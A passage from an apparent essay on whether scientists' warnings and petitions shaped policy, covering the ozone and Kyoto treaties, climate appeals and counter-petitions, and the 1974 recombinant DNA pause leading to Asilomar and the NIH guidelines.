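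This shows that governments did not wait for proof, but it does not count against Haas, because experts can share a theory and a policy aim before anyone has measured the damage. The early rules were also easier to justify because people could do without CFC sprays. Refrigerators and air conditioners were harder to do without, and strict limits on those uses came only after the assessments of the mid-1980s.

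Without Molina and Rowland, other scientists would probably have discovered the danger within a few years. Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone had already worked out that chlorine could destroy ozone, and James Lovelock had found CFCs building up in the air. It is less certain that anyone else would have called for a boycott so soon.

### Montreal and Kyoto

Sunstein argues that the United States supported the Montreal Protocol mainly because it had much to gain. The EPA estimated that the treaty would bring the country $3,575 billion in benefits and cost it $21 billion, in 1985 dollars. Even if no other country had joined, the same measures would have brought the United States $1,373 billion in benefits, or about $65 for every dollar spent.

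The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited greenhouse gas emissions from industrialised countries, looked like a much worse bargain. Sunstein relies on estimates by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer, who put the most likely cost to the United States at $325 billion. Their estimates ranged from $91 billion with worldwide trading of emission permits to $852 billion without effective trading. In prominent analyses, the expected benefits to the United States were far smaller than the costs, and the country never ratified the treaty.

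The EPA's ozone figures depend on a forecast that, without controls, skin cancer would kill more than five million Americans by 2165, and on a low discount rate, which gives distant deaths more weight. Sunstein acknowledges that the agency may have wanted the treaty to look good but argues that officials' perceptions are what matter. There is some evidence that those perceptions did matter. In 1987 Reagan's Council of Economic Advisers also found that the benefits far outweighed the costs, and Benedick called its study "a major break" in the fight within the administration.

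This explanation complements the scientific one, because economists needed the scientists' forecasts of ozone loss to estimate the number of deaths. It also helps explain why a warning from two chemists could have so much influence, since acting on it was cheap and the harm was a cancer that people already feared.

Daniel Magraw (2008), an environmental lawyer, replied that Sunstein underestimated how many more activities cause climate change than ozone depletion, and how much more governments must do about it. Maxwell and Briscoe also doubted that the ozone treaty could serve as a model for climate policy. Fewer than half a dozen large chemical companies stood to profit from ozone rules, while the costs were spread thinly among their customers. Maxwell and Briscoe expected climate rules to impose heavy costs on particular industries and to spread the benefits widely.

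Governments borrowed the practice of organised scientific assessment for climate change. In the summer of 1987, while preparing for Montreal, Benedick proposed an official international body to assess climate science, because findings from a small, largely self-selected group of scientists carried too little weight. Some officials who disliked environmental regulation supported the idea because they hoped to control the science, and environmental groups feared that they would succeed. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change began work the following year.

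## Climate: repeated warnings and rival petitions

Climate scientists have had an official channel to governments since 1988, when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) began work. They have also signed public appeals for more than thirty years, some with over 10,000 signatures. Most of these appeals came too late to affect the nearest policy decision or asked for too much at once. The case that best supports an effect on policy is Germany in 2019, where researchers backed a protest movement that was already drawing large crowds.

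### Seven appeals

The last column of the table gives a major decision that followed each statement, whether or not the statement contributed to it.

| Date | Statement | Signers | Main demand | Decision that followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1990 | Appeal by US scientists to President George H. W. Bush | About 700 members of the National Academy of Sciences | Prompt action against global warming | US law funds research but sets no emission limits, November 1990 |
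| November 1992 | World Scientists' Warning to Humanity | About 1,700 | Change in five areas, from energy to population | A US energy tax dies in the Senate, 1993 |
| February 1997 | US economists' statement | More than 2,000 | Market measures such as carbon taxes or auctioned permits | Senate votes 95–0 for the Byrd–Hagel resolution, July 1997 |
| September 1997 | World Scientists' Call for Action | More than 1,500 | Binding cuts below 1990 levels | Kyoto Protocol, December 1997 |
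| November 2017 | World Scientists' Warning: A Second Notice | 15,364 | Broad environmental change | Rules for carrying out the Paris Agreement, December 2018 |
| January 2019 | US economists' statement on carbon dividends | More than 3,500 | A rising carbon tax, with the revenue paid back to citizens | Congress chooses subsidies instead, August 2022 |
| November 2019 | Scientists' declaration of a climate emergency | More than 11,000 | Change in six areas, from energy to population | European Green Deal, December 2019 |

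Climate change drew attention before any of these statements. In the summer of 1988, during record heat and a drought so bad that barges could barely use the Mississippi, the climate scientist James Hansen told reporters that "the greenhouse effect is here". The weather was the focusing event, and Hansen gave people an explanation for it. The American Institute of Physics reports in its history of American climate politics that the number of climate bills in Congress reached a record later that year, and that hearings and other congressional activity peaked in 1989.

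By the time of the 1990 appeal, the people around Bush had largely made up their minds. His chief of staff, John Sununu, was a mechanical engineer who believed he could prove that global warming was an illusion. In February 1990 Bush told an IPCC meeting in Washington that climate policies must be "consistent with economic growth and free market principles", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Cautions Against Global Warming Steps That Burden Industry*. Physics Today, the American Institute of Physics' magazine, reported that Bush also committed $1 billion to new studies. Sununu had reportedly cut passages on global warming that the head of the EPA wanted in the speech.

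The dates suggest that the scientists' appeal did not produce the research money. Senator Joe Biden's Global Climate Protection Act of 1987 had already called for a national research programme, and officials had drawn up a plan in 1989. The White House also had its own reason to fund research. A memorandum that it released by accident recommended answering concern about warming by raising "the many uncertainties", and funding more research suited that approach because it gave politicians a reason to wait.

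### The warning after Rio

In June 1992 governments meeting in Rio de Janeiro agreed on the UN climate convention, which asked industrialised countries to aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. The US Senate approved the convention in October. The World Scientists' Warning appeared in November, too late to influence either decision.

*1992 World Scientists' Warning to Humanity* (Kendall, 1992) was also hard to act on because it did not make clear which bills officials should support. It called on governments to protect the environment, manage resources better, stabilise population, reduce poverty and ensure sexual equality, all at the same time. It gave climate change only a few sentences, which described predictions of warming as "still uncertain" and the possible effects as ranging from tolerable to very severe.

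The Union of Concerned Scientists (1994), an American group chaired by Henry Kendall, organised the warning and recruited signers from leading scientific academies on several continents. Of the signers, 104 had won Nobel prizes. Newspapers paid little attention, and a few months later Peace Magazine's *World scientists' warning to humanity* complained that the media had "virtually ignored" the warning. The Union now calls parts of the text "deeply problematic" because it dwelt on population growth and only briefly mentioned consumption by the rich.

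Bill Clinton took office two months after the warning, and his vice president, Al Gore, had held hearings on global warming for years. The administration proposed a tax on the energy content of fuels. The House narrowly passed it, but it failed in the Senate, where industry and Republicans opposed it. Democrats later saw the tax as one reason they lost Congress in 1994. The new president already agreed with the scientists and still could not pass a climate tax, which suggests that the main obstacle was the Senate rather than a lack of warnings.

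### Kyoto and the Senate

One of the two 1997 appeals came before the Senate vote and the other came after it. Economists published the first in February, while diplomats were preparing for the Kyoto conference. They argued that the United States could use market measures to cut emissions without lowering living standards. This answered the main objection to a treaty, and it came early enough to influence policy.

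On 24 July Clinton held a public discussion with three Nobel laureates and four other scientists and declared that global warming was "no longer a theory, but now a fact", as the Los Angeles Times' *Threat of Global Warming Is 'for Real,' Clinton Declares* reported. The same day, a representative of American manufacturers urged Congress to resist binding targets. The next day the Senate voted 95–0 for Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel's resolution. It opposed any treaty that bound industrialised countries without also setting limits for developing countries in the same period, or that would seriously harm the US economy.

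Senators who wanted a climate treaty, such as John Kerry, also voted for the resolution. They could accept the science and still object to exempting China and India, so the unanimous vote was not quite a total defeat for the scientists.

Two months later, the Union of Concerned Scientists' *World Scientists' Call for Action (1997)* asked for binding emissions cuts by industrialised nations on a short timetable, with developing nations to join "over time". More than 1,500 scientists from 63 countries signed it. The Senate had just said it would reject a treaty much like this. The organisers were aiming at the White House. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Science Summit On Climate Change* (1997), they scheduled the launch for 30 September, six days before a White House meeting on climate, and presented it as a reply to a "multi-million dollar ad campaign" by fossil fuel companies.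 Helm's *1,500 Scientists Urge Cuts In Emissions To Curb Warming* reports that Kendall handed the declaration to Bruce Babbitt, the secretary of the interior.

The administration certainly received the statement. In October Clinton proposed returning emissions to 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012, which was less than the signers wanted. The United States agreed to a further cut at Kyoto in December, after Gore intervened to save the talks. Bargaining at the conference best explains that change, since the Europeans were asking for much more. Clinton never submitted the protocol to the Senate, because he knew it would lose.

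### Letters as ammunition

Later appeals left clearer traces in Congress. In July 2003, 745 American scientists signed a letter on the state of climate science, and by October a similar letter had 990 names. Senator John McCain had the July letter entered into the congressional record, according to *Climate petitions and open letters*, a 2009 online catalogue. He was answering Senator James Inhofe, who had cited researchers who said he misrepresented their work. McCain and Joseph Lieberman were sponsoring a bill to limit emissions with tradable permits, and the Senate rejected it 55 to 43 that October.

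This is the kind of documentary evidence that was missing for Pauling's petition. But McCain already supported limits, and he used the letter against a colleague who was never going to support them. Nothing suggests that it swayed any senator whose position was between theirs. In May 2008 Common Dreams (2008) reported that 1,700 scientists, six of them Nobel laureates, had called for immediate emissions cuts days before the Senate debated another climate bill. Supporters still could not get the bill to a final vote.

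The economists who signed the January 2019 statement included 27 Nobel laureates and all the living former chairs of the Federal Reserve. They proposed a carbon tax with equal rebates for everyone. The large climate law that Congress passed in 2022 relied mainly on subsidies instead, which economists generally consider a more expensive way to cut emissions. Canada did adopt a carbon price with rebates, but under a law passed in 2018, before the American statement. It abolished the charge for consumers in 2025, after the opposition had campaigned against it for years. Canada's experience suggests that the proposal lacked support from voters, and more signatures from economists would have done little to change that.

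The scientists' emergency declaration of November 2019 fails the timing test in Europe. The European Parliament declared a climate emergency later that month, and the European Commission presented its Green Deal in December. But Britain's parliament had already declared an emergency in May, and Ursula von der Leyen had promised the Green Deal in July, when she was seeking the votes to become Commission president.

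### Scientists for Future

By early 2019, German pupils had been skipping school on Fridays for months to demand climate action, following the example of Greta Thunberg in Stockholm. Some politicians told them to go back to class. Christian Lindner, leader of the liberal Free Democrats, said climate policy was a matter for professionals.

On 12 March researchers calling themselves Scientists for Future presented a statement in Berlin declaring that the young protesters' concerns were justified. Three days later pupils held their first worldwide strike. More than 26,000 researchers in Germany, Austria and Switzerland eventually signed the statement. It was better targeted than most climate appeals because people were already arguing about whether the pupils knew what they were talking about, and scientists could answer that question with authority.

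In November the Bundestag passed Germany's first national climate law, which required emissions in 2030 to be at least 55 per cent below their 1990 level and set a yearly limit for each part of the economy. Much of its content predated the campaigns by the scientists and the pupils. Germany had adopted the 55 per cent target in 2010, and the governing parties had promised the law in their coalition agreement of 2018. The environment minister, Svenja Schulze, had circulated a draft in February 2019, a month before the scientists' statement. The finance ministry had another reason to act, because European Union rules would require Germany to buy emission rights from other countries if it missed its targets.

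The protests probably deserve part of the credit for the law. Schulze's conservative partners had been resisting her draft. In May the Greens won about a fifth of the German vote in the European election, almost double their previous share, and pushed her Social Democrats into third place. The government announced its climate package on 20 September, while hundreds of thousands of people were demonstrating across the country. Without that pressure, the coalition might well have delayed the law or passed a weaker one.

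The researchers' contribution is harder to see. Their statement probably made the pupils harder to dismiss as truants and gave journalists and teachers a respectable reason to take them seriously. That influence was indirect, and there is no well-known minute or memoir in which a minister says the statement persuaded them. The strikes were also growing quickly before it appeared. As a rough comparison, Sweden passed a climate law in 2017, the year before Thunberg's first protest, so a country could adopt such a law without mass strikes.

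The biggest improvement to the German law followed a 2021 ruling by the Federal Constitutional Court. The court found that the 2019 law left too much of the emissions cuts until after 2030 and so endangered the freedom of younger people. Some of the plaintiffs were young activists, and the judges relied heavily on official assessments, including the IPCC's. Parliament then raised the 2030 target to 65 per cent and set a net-zero deadline of 2045. In 2024 a later government loosened the yearly limits for each sector but kept the overall targets.

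### Counter-statements

Opponents of climate policy were also collecting signatures by 1992, when the Heidelberg Appeal appeared just before the Rio summit. Michel Salomon, a French doctor and journalist, organised it, and tobacco industry documents later linked it to a lobbying firm that worked for asbestos producers. Its signers, eventually several thousand, warned against an irrational ideology opposed to scientific and industrial progress but did not mention climate change. Many of the Nobel laureates among them signed Kendall's warning a few months later. The two positions were compatible, since a person can dislike irrational environmentalism and still worry about the environment. Opponents of climate rules nevertheless presented the Heidelberg Appeal as proof that scientists were divided.

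S. Fred Singer, an American physicist who ran a small policy group, organised the Leipzig Declaration on climate change after a conference in 1995 and revised it in 1997. It listed only about a hundred names, including those of some television weather presenters. When a Danish broadcaster tried to contact the Europeans listed, about a dozen said they had never signed.

The Oregon Petition of 1998, by far the largest counter-statement, urged the United States to reject the Kyoto Protocol and similar agreements. Arthur Robinson's Oregon Institute of Science and Medicine circulated it by mail with a covering letter from Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the National Academy of Sciences who had led a committee of scientists supporting Star Wars. The mailing also included a manuscript laid out almost exactly like an article in the Academy's journal.

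The National Academy of Sciences' *Statement of the Council of the NAS Regarding Global Change Petition* (1998) denied any connection with the petition. The council, with one member abstaining, pointed out that no peer-reviewed journal had published the manuscript and that the Academy had concluded in its own study that the threat was serious enough "to merit prompt responses". Sherwood Rowland and Ralph Cicerone, two of the chemists who had warned about the ozone layer, sat on the council.

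The organisers eventually claimed more than 31,000 signers. Anyone with a university degree in science could qualify, and the public list gave names and sometimes degrees but no employer or field. *Climate petitions and open letters* reports that spot checks found very few signers who had published research related to climate. It also covers the Manhattan Declaration of 2008, another text by people who doubted the need for emissions cuts. Its organisers published a separate list, which outsiders could at least check, of 197 people they considered qualified. Of these, 121 had doctorates and just under 40 were working university professors.

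Lists of supporters of climate action deserve the same scrutiny. The signers of the second warning came from many branches of science, and most did not study the atmosphere. But the warning's claims about warming did not depend on the signatures, because the IPCC and the national academies had examined the evidence and reached similar conclusions. No comparable assessment supported the Oregon Petition.

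Hagel and other opponents of Kyoto cited the petition, but it came months after the Senate had voted 95–0, so it cannot explain that vote either. They used it to defend a position that senators already held. In the American Institute of Physics' account, the petition's allies did more in person than through written statements. The Global Climate Coalition, funded by dozens of large corporations, lobbied officials face to face in Washington and at international meetings. From about 1990, Republicans also brought sceptical scientists to congressional hearings, mostly the same half-dozen people year after year. These few witnesses were enough to make a hearing look evenly balanced, and they gave politicians "cover for doing nothing".

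One open letter can prompt another, as happened in Canada. In April 2006 climate sceptics wrote to the new prime minister, Stephen Harper, and climate scientists sent him a reply the same month. In 2007, 100 sceptics, about half of whom had signed the sceptics' 2006 letter, wrote to the UN secretary-general. In 2008, 130 Canadian climate scientists wrote to Harper again. Someone who read only the headlines could reasonably have concluded that experts were evenly divided.

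Opponents have since written an official report, which is more useful to a government than a petition. The US Department of Energy published it in July 2025. The five researchers who wrote it thought other scientists had exaggerated the dangers of warming. The EPA cited the report when proposing to withdraw its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, the legal basis for most federal climate rules. More than 85 climate scientists responded with a joint chapter-by-chapter review of over 400 pages. The review took much more work than signing a letter, but it gave courts and officials specific errors to consider.

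### What the authors wanted

Letter-writers do not always expect to change a law. Graminius (2020), in *Conflating scholarly and science communication practices*, studied nine European climate letters from 2018 and 2019 and conducted 13 interviews with people who had started or helped write them. The interviews covered about two-thirds of the letters. The Scientists for Future writers did not respond, so the study relies on the text of their statement alone.

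The letter writers said they were writing for politicians and citizens. When asked what impact they hoped for, they often mentioned changing behaviour or reaching as many people as possible, which are much vaguer aims than a vote on a bill. Only seven of the 17 letters in Graminius's full collection had a formal addressee, and officials can easily ignore a letter addressed to nobody in particular.

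Graminius (2022), in *Fast-food information, information quality and information gap*, describes how many letter writers believed that the public debate lacked information and that they could fill the gap. Yet the letters also criticised politicians for failing to act on what they already knew. Graminius notes the paradox of trying to solve an information problem with more information. If politicians knew the facts and had other reasons for inaction, another summary was unlikely to move them.

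The way researchers write these letters may help to explain why so many are vague. All the letters in the study went through a kind of peer review, which some authors called among the most rigorous they had experienced. Authors also needed signatures, and several toned down their letters or made them less specific to satisfy reviewers and supporters with more cautious views about solutions. Seeking more signatures may therefore make a letter less precise. The laureates who agreed in 1992 that humanity needed "a new ethic" might not have agreed on the level of a petrol tax.

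Collecting signatures introduced the authors to colleagues in other fields, and some felt that they now belonged to a group that would do more together. They also felt frustrated. Most described themselves as powerless, including people with senior posts and good media contacts, and many regretted that universities gave them little credit for the work. Graminius (2024), in *Publishing strategies and professional demarcations*, found that the authors adapted to what they thought newspapers wanted in order to get published, which in the interviews meant famous names, confrontation and good timing.

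One Swedish group gave up on its letter after news outlets rejected it. Graminius heard about the letter only because another interviewee mentioned it.

### Emissions, rules and research money

Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose from roughly 23 billion tonnes a year in the early 1990s to about 38 billion in 2025. *World Scientists' Warning to Humanity* (Ripple, Wolf and colleagues, 2017) reviewed the 25 years since Kendall's 1992 appeal and found that most of the trends the appeal had warned about had worsened. Ozone was the main exception, and governments had agreed on the Montreal Protocol before the appeal.

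Emissions might have risen faster without the warnings, and some countries cut theirs. By 2024 Germany's greenhouse gas emissions had fallen to about half their 1990 level, partly because East German industry collapsed. American emissions dropped below their 1990 level around 2020, about twenty years after the date set at Rio, largely because power companies replaced coal with cheaper natural gas and renewables.

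Climate policy in the European Union and the United States has moved in opposite directions since 2025. At the end of that year, the EU's governments and parliament agreed to cut emissions by 90 per cent by 2040, though countries can meet part of the target by paying for reductions abroad. In the United States, Congress repealed or shortened many of the 2022 clean-energy subsidies in July 2025. President Donald Trump took the country out of the Paris Agreement for the second time in January 2026, and that month he also ordered its withdrawal from the Rio convention. Thousands of scientists had warned him since 2016 against ignoring climate science. Gleick records that 376 members of the National Academy of Sciences said in a September 2016 letter that leaving Paris would damage the country's credibility.

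American climate scientists had the most success with research funding, at least until recently. The federal programme that Congress created in 1990 was spending more than $1 billion a year by 1991 and $1.8 billion by 1995, although a good part of this was existing money relabelled. According to the American Institute of Physics, the concern about climate in those decades had "only one solid result", a stronger research effort. By 2015 the budget was about $2.5 billion, barely more than in 1995 after inflation.

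Public appeals were probably not the main reason for this. The Institute's history credits a general rise in science budgets and the public alarm of 1988. It also describes an earlier method that worked well, in which leading climate scientists settled their differences in private, agreed on a short list of priorities that officials could fund, and then put their joint prestige behind it. These scientists clearly stood to gain from the money, which made the request easy to understand but also let critics accuse them of raising alarm for their own benefit.

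That support is now less secure. In April 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the people writing the next national climate assessment and cancelled the contract for the staff who coordinated the research programme. It also proposed to abolish the main research office of NOAA, the federal weather and ocean agency, but Congress continued to fund the office for 2026.

### Does repetition help?

Weart writes in *The Discovery of Global Warming* that in the 1970s, predictions of a future climate disaster sounded no different from the many other threats that newspapers had been reporting for a century. A repeated warning is also less newsworthy than the first, because readers have heard it before and their lives may seem much the same. If a warning includes a deadline, as Kendall's did when he wrote of "one or a few decades", the next appeal has to explain what happened to that deadline.

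Organisers have therefore looked for something new to offer. The 2017 warning marked the anniversary of the 1992 one and had nine times as many signers. The total later approached 20,000, according to the University of Gothenburg's *Close to 20,000 scientists now signed the second warning to humanity*. The 2019 statement used the word "emergency". Neither approach can continue indefinitely, because a record number of signers is harder to beat each time and few words are stronger than "emergency".

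The case for repeating appeals is that most people learn about a problem gradually. In 1981 little more than a third of American adults said they had heard or read about the greenhouse effect, while today nearly all have. Each appeal gives journalists a reason to cover the subject again and may reach some readers for the first time. Experiments have also tested whether hearing that scientists agree changes people's minds. But hot summers, IPCC reports and television also raised awareness, and it is hard to use opinion polls to separate their effects from that of a letter. The growth in awareness before 1990 happened without any of the appeals in the table.

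Slow work on policy proposals has a better record than repeated warnings. In February 2009, during the financial crisis, Congress quickly passed an $800 billion plan to revive the economy. Officials and legislators had climate programmes ready, so about $26 billion went to those programmes, far more than the country had ever spent on climate change. Few people noticed at the time, but the American Institute of Physics credits the money with starting the country's shift to a low-carbon economy over the next decade.

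## The 1974 call to pause recombinant DNA research

In July 1974, eleven American biologists asked colleagues worldwide to stop certain recombinant DNA experiments, and as far as anyone knows, their colleagues did. Within two years of the letter, the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of biomedical research, had issued detailed safety rules. The 2017 climate warning had about 1,400 times as many signers as the biologists' letter.

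### Genes in new hosts

By the early 1970s biologists had enzymes that cut DNA so that pieces from different species would fit together. For example, they could join toad DNA to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry separately from their chromosome. They could then put the plasmid into the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, which copied the toad DNA along with its own every time it divided. Biologists call DNA joined in this way recombinant DNA.

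The choice of bacterium caused much of the worry. *E. coli* lives in the human gut and exchanges genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. Nobody knew what would happen if a laboratory strain carrying a toxin gene or tumour virus DNA escaped.

Most escaped strains would probably die out, because useless extra genes tend to slow a bacterium's growth. The National Institutes of Health's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) includes a calculation for a new strain that makes up 90 per cent of a population but grows 10 per cent more slowly than its natural rival. After 207 generations, or less than nine days if the bacteria divide every hour, the new strain would make up only one in a million of the population. But a gene for antibiotic resistance could help its host survive, and by the summer of 1973 biologists had put one into *E. coli*.

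### The letter and the pause

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, got a phone call from a colleague, Robert Pollack, who asked why he was planning to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in small laboratory animals, into *E. coli*. According to Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, Berg dismissed the objection at first but abandoned the plan a few months later.

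In June 1973, most attendees at the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids in New Hampshire voted to alert the National Academy of Sciences to the possible risks of recombinant DNA. The conference chairs, Singer and Soll (1973), wrote that some of these molecules could endanger laboratory workers and the public, and suggested that the Academy form a committee. The Academy asked Berg for help, and he chaired the group that wrote the 1974 letter.

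Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists "throughout the world" to put off two types of experiment:

- giving bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that they did not already carry, or new combinations of resistance genes
- joining DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA

They asked colleagues only to think carefully before putting animal DNA into bacteria. They also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, to consider setting up a committee to oversee risk research and write guidelines. They called for an international meeting early the following year. They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the pause would delay worthwhile research.

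Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that the pause was "universally observed". Nobody inspected laboratories to check, and Cobb notes that the Soviet Union had secretly begun using recombinant DNA to develop weapons before the pause ended. Scientists also gave up fairly little, since the pause lasted seven months and they could continue other work with recombinant DNA.

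### Asilomar and the NIH rules

About 150 people, including 16 journalists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now opposed the pause. Most participants agreed to end it, provided that laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated risk.

*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) listed experiments that scientists should still put off. These included copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes, copying toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make harmful products. The participants found it encouraging that they could breed weakened bacteria and viruses that would struggle to survive outside a laboratory.

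NIH created its advisory committee on 7 October 1974, ten weeks after the letter appeared. The committee's official task included "developing procedures which will minimize the spread of such molecules", a phrase copied from the letter. This is clearer documentary evidence of influence than Pauling's petition or the climate appeals left.

The committee adopted the Asilomar recommendations as a stopgap and then debated three drafts of its own guidelines. Most critics who wrote in about an early draft thought it too lax. On 23 June 1976 the NIH director, Donald Fredrickson, issued the final guidelines, which were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations, according to the agency's announcement (National Institutes of Health, 1976).

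Compliance had been voluntary until then. NIH paid for the vast majority of recombinant DNA research, so it could now enforce the rules through its grants. Applicants had to estimate the hazard of each experiment and certify that they had a suitable laboratory, and reviewers checked both. Their institutions had to set up biohazard committees. Researchers who broke the rules would lose their funding.

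The guidelines set four levels of physical containment:

| Level | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| P1 | Standard laboratory practice on open benches |
| P2 | Restricted access during experiments; safety cabinets for work that releases many airborne droplets |
| P3 | Separation from public areas; air flowing inwards; safety cabinets for all work with open vessels |
| P4 | A separate building or sealed area with air locks, showers and treatment of waste and exhaust air |

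Experiments with *E. coli* also had three levels of biological containment. At EK1, researchers used a standard laboratory strain, which rarely settles in the human gut. At EK2, they had to use a strain weakened so that no more than about one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. At EK3, they also had to confirm this low survival rate by testing the strain in animals.

Under the NIH guidelines, a biologist who wanted to cut up all of a monkey's DNA and put the unsorted fragments into *E. coli* needed either a P4 laboratory with an EK2 strain or a P3 laboratory with an EK3 strain (Singer, 1977, *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*). Monkey DNA was a particular concern because it might contain viruses that could infect people. NIH had approved no EK3 strains by January 1977, so the biologist would have needed one of the country's few P4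 laboratories. The same experiment with bird DNA required only a P3 laboratory and an EK2 strain.

### Why eleven names were enough

The signers could have done the experiments they were asking colleagues to give up. Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, two of the eleven signers, had helped develop the technique, and the letter cites experiments by them and two others who signed. By contrast, many of the physicists who refused Star Wars money had little chance of receiving any, and other researchers took it. In 1974 the recombinant DNA field was still small enough for a few leading laboratories to set an example.

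The request was also specific, which helped. A biologist could easily tell whether a planned experiment was on the list, whereas someone who agreed with Kendall's 1992 warning had to work out what to do about energy, poverty and population. The planned meeting gave the signers a date to reconsider the pause, which made it easier to accept.

The letter was also aimed at an official who could act on it. The NIH director could appoint a committee and attach conditions to grants without waiting for Congress to pass a law. The signers were insiders, writing as a committee of the National Academy of Sciences with its endorsement. Several of the same people then helped carry out the plan. David Hogness, a signer, chaired the group that drafted the first version of the guidelines, and Maxine Singer, who worked at NIH, helped organise Asilomar. They come close to being what Haas called an epistemic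 community.

Businesses put up little organised opposition because nobody yet had a product to sell. NIH might eventually have written rules without the 1974 letter, since scientists at the Gordon Conference had already raised the alarm. Britain drew up similar guidelines, but British scientists had read the same letter, so this does not show what would have happened without it. The best guess is that rules would have come later, after more laboratories had taken up the technique.

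### Cambridge and Congress

Other federal agencies adopted the guidelines, but private companies were free to ignore them. Most complied, according to Johnson's *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (1982).

Local governments could go further than NIH. In June 1976 a newspaper article, "Biohazards at Harvard", reached Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts. Harvard was planning a P3 laboratory despite objections from some of its own biologists. At public hearings Vellucci asked why anyone would put such a laboratory in one of the country's most densely populated cities. The city council halted all recombinant DNA work for three months and appointed a review board that included clerical workers, physicians and neighbourhood leaders (Scheffler, 2025, in *Asilomar Goes Underground*).

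The board decided that the research could go ahead under stricter rules than NIH's, and in 1977 the city wrote those rules into law and banned P4 work. David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, wrote to the provost of MIT, "We need to be cloning now." He complained that the city was forbidding experiments that NIH allowed.

Congress considered a national law on recombinant DNA research in 1977 and 1978. Some bills would have licensed laboratories, and at least one would have stopped all the research until someone had assessed the risks. Two major bills, S. 1217 in the Senate and H.R. 11192 in the House, got through committee, but neither came to a vote of the full chamber.

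Scientists had lobbied against the bills, as Susan Wright describes in the chapter "Derailing Legislation" in *Molecular Politics*. In 1977 participants at the Gordon Conference, where the alarm had begun four years earlier, signed an open letter urging Congress not to restrict the research too heavily. But some scientists wanted wider rules. In March 1977 Singer wrote to a colleague that the NIH guidelines should also cover private industry, though she warned against leaving regulation to local authorities.

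Berg later wrote that researchers had "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology", as *Trust in Science* quotes him. They may therefore have called for the pause partly to avoid a law. The NIH rules and the lack of any known accident made it easier to argue that Congress did not need to act.

NIH began to relax the guidelines in 1978. In 1980 it lowered the requirements for many experiments with the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which researchers used in about 80 per cent of studies. In 1981 it exempted work with that strain. Baltimore and a colleague proposed making the guidelines voluntary, but in February 1982 the committee voted 17–3 for a version that kept them compulsory for institutions with NIH funding.

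The good safety record could have meant either that the danger was small or that the precautions were working. Serious harm still did not appear as the precautions were gradually relaxed, which helped to show that the danger was small. The signers had probably overestimated it, but they had said at the start that they had little evidence, and the guidelines were designed to change as more came in.

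### What Asilomar left out

Baltimore opened the Asilomar conference by ruling out any discussion of biological weapons. He said recombinant DNA was possibly "the most potent technology for biological warfare", but that the meeting was not designed to deal with that question. One working group wanted the final statement to call for a treaty against genetically altered weapons. Baltimore explained that the organisers had left the call out because participants disagreed about whether it would infringe the freedom of research.

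Leaving weapons out of the Asilomar statement was easier to defend after the event. The Biological Weapons Convention, agreed in 1972, came into force a month after Asilomar, and a US government lawyer confirmed that it covered weapons made with recombinant DNA. In 1982 the NIH committee cited this coverage as its reason for not adding a weapons ban to its guidelines. The Soviet Union had joined the convention and continued its biological weapons programme regardless, so a sentence in the Asilomar statement would hardly have stopped it. Discussing weapons at Asilomar might still have alerted more biologists to the danger.

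GMWatch (2025), a group critical of genetic engineering, quotes the historian Charles Weiner's objection that the conference dealt with "the means, not the ends". Participants discussed how to keep bacteria inside a laboratory but not whether anyone should alter human genes. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, had sent an open letter demanding public participation. None of its members attended, and Sydney Brenner, one of the organisers, said most people read the letter and threw it away.

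Berg defended the early caution, and according to the National Library of Medicine he thought it may have contributed much to the technology's later success. The narrow agenda probably also made agreement possible, because the participants could draw up provisional safety levels in four days but could not have settled the ethics of altering human genes in that time.

Biologists later called for other pauses, and AI researchers drew up a set of principles at Asilomar in 2017. By 2025, the fiftieth anniversary of the original Asilomar conference, some scholars doubted that it was a good model. *Taking responsibility* argued that scientific self-regulation protected researchers' autonomy in the short run but ultimately "engendered reactive distrust". Scientists and others held an anniversary conference at Asilomar in February 2025, and critics issued a statement questioning its democratic legitimacy,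 GMWatch reported in *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025). Participants later published 27 "entreaties" on governing biotechnology, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*.

Scheffler's history of the Boston area suggests that scientists had less to fear from public involvement than they thought. In 1981 about 200 residents of Somerville, a neighbouring city with no recombinant DNA law, came to discuss a laboratory planned by the company Genetics Institute. The city would not issue a permit. The company tried Boston, met more protests, and moved in 1982 to Cambridge, where the rules were strict but settled. When another company, Biogen, applied to expand in Cambridge that year, nobody came to the hearings to object.

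By then the city also wanted the jobs and taxes. Before the vote on the Genetics Institute's new site, Vellucci told its chief executive privately that he would "roast" him at the public hearing but wanted the company to come.

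## Dangerous pathogens, edited embryos, mirror life and DNA orders, 2012–2026

Biologists who have issued warnings since 2012 work in a much larger field than the signers of the 1974 letter did, and many laboratories in that field do not depend on American government money. They have warned about viruses that researchers make more infectious, children born from edited embryos, bacteria built from mirror-image molecules, and synthetic DNA that companies might sell to someone who would misuse it.

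| Warning | Request | Aimed at | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen research, July 2014 | Curtail experiments that create potential pandemic viruses until the risks are clear | Scientists and funders | US funding pause, October 2014 |
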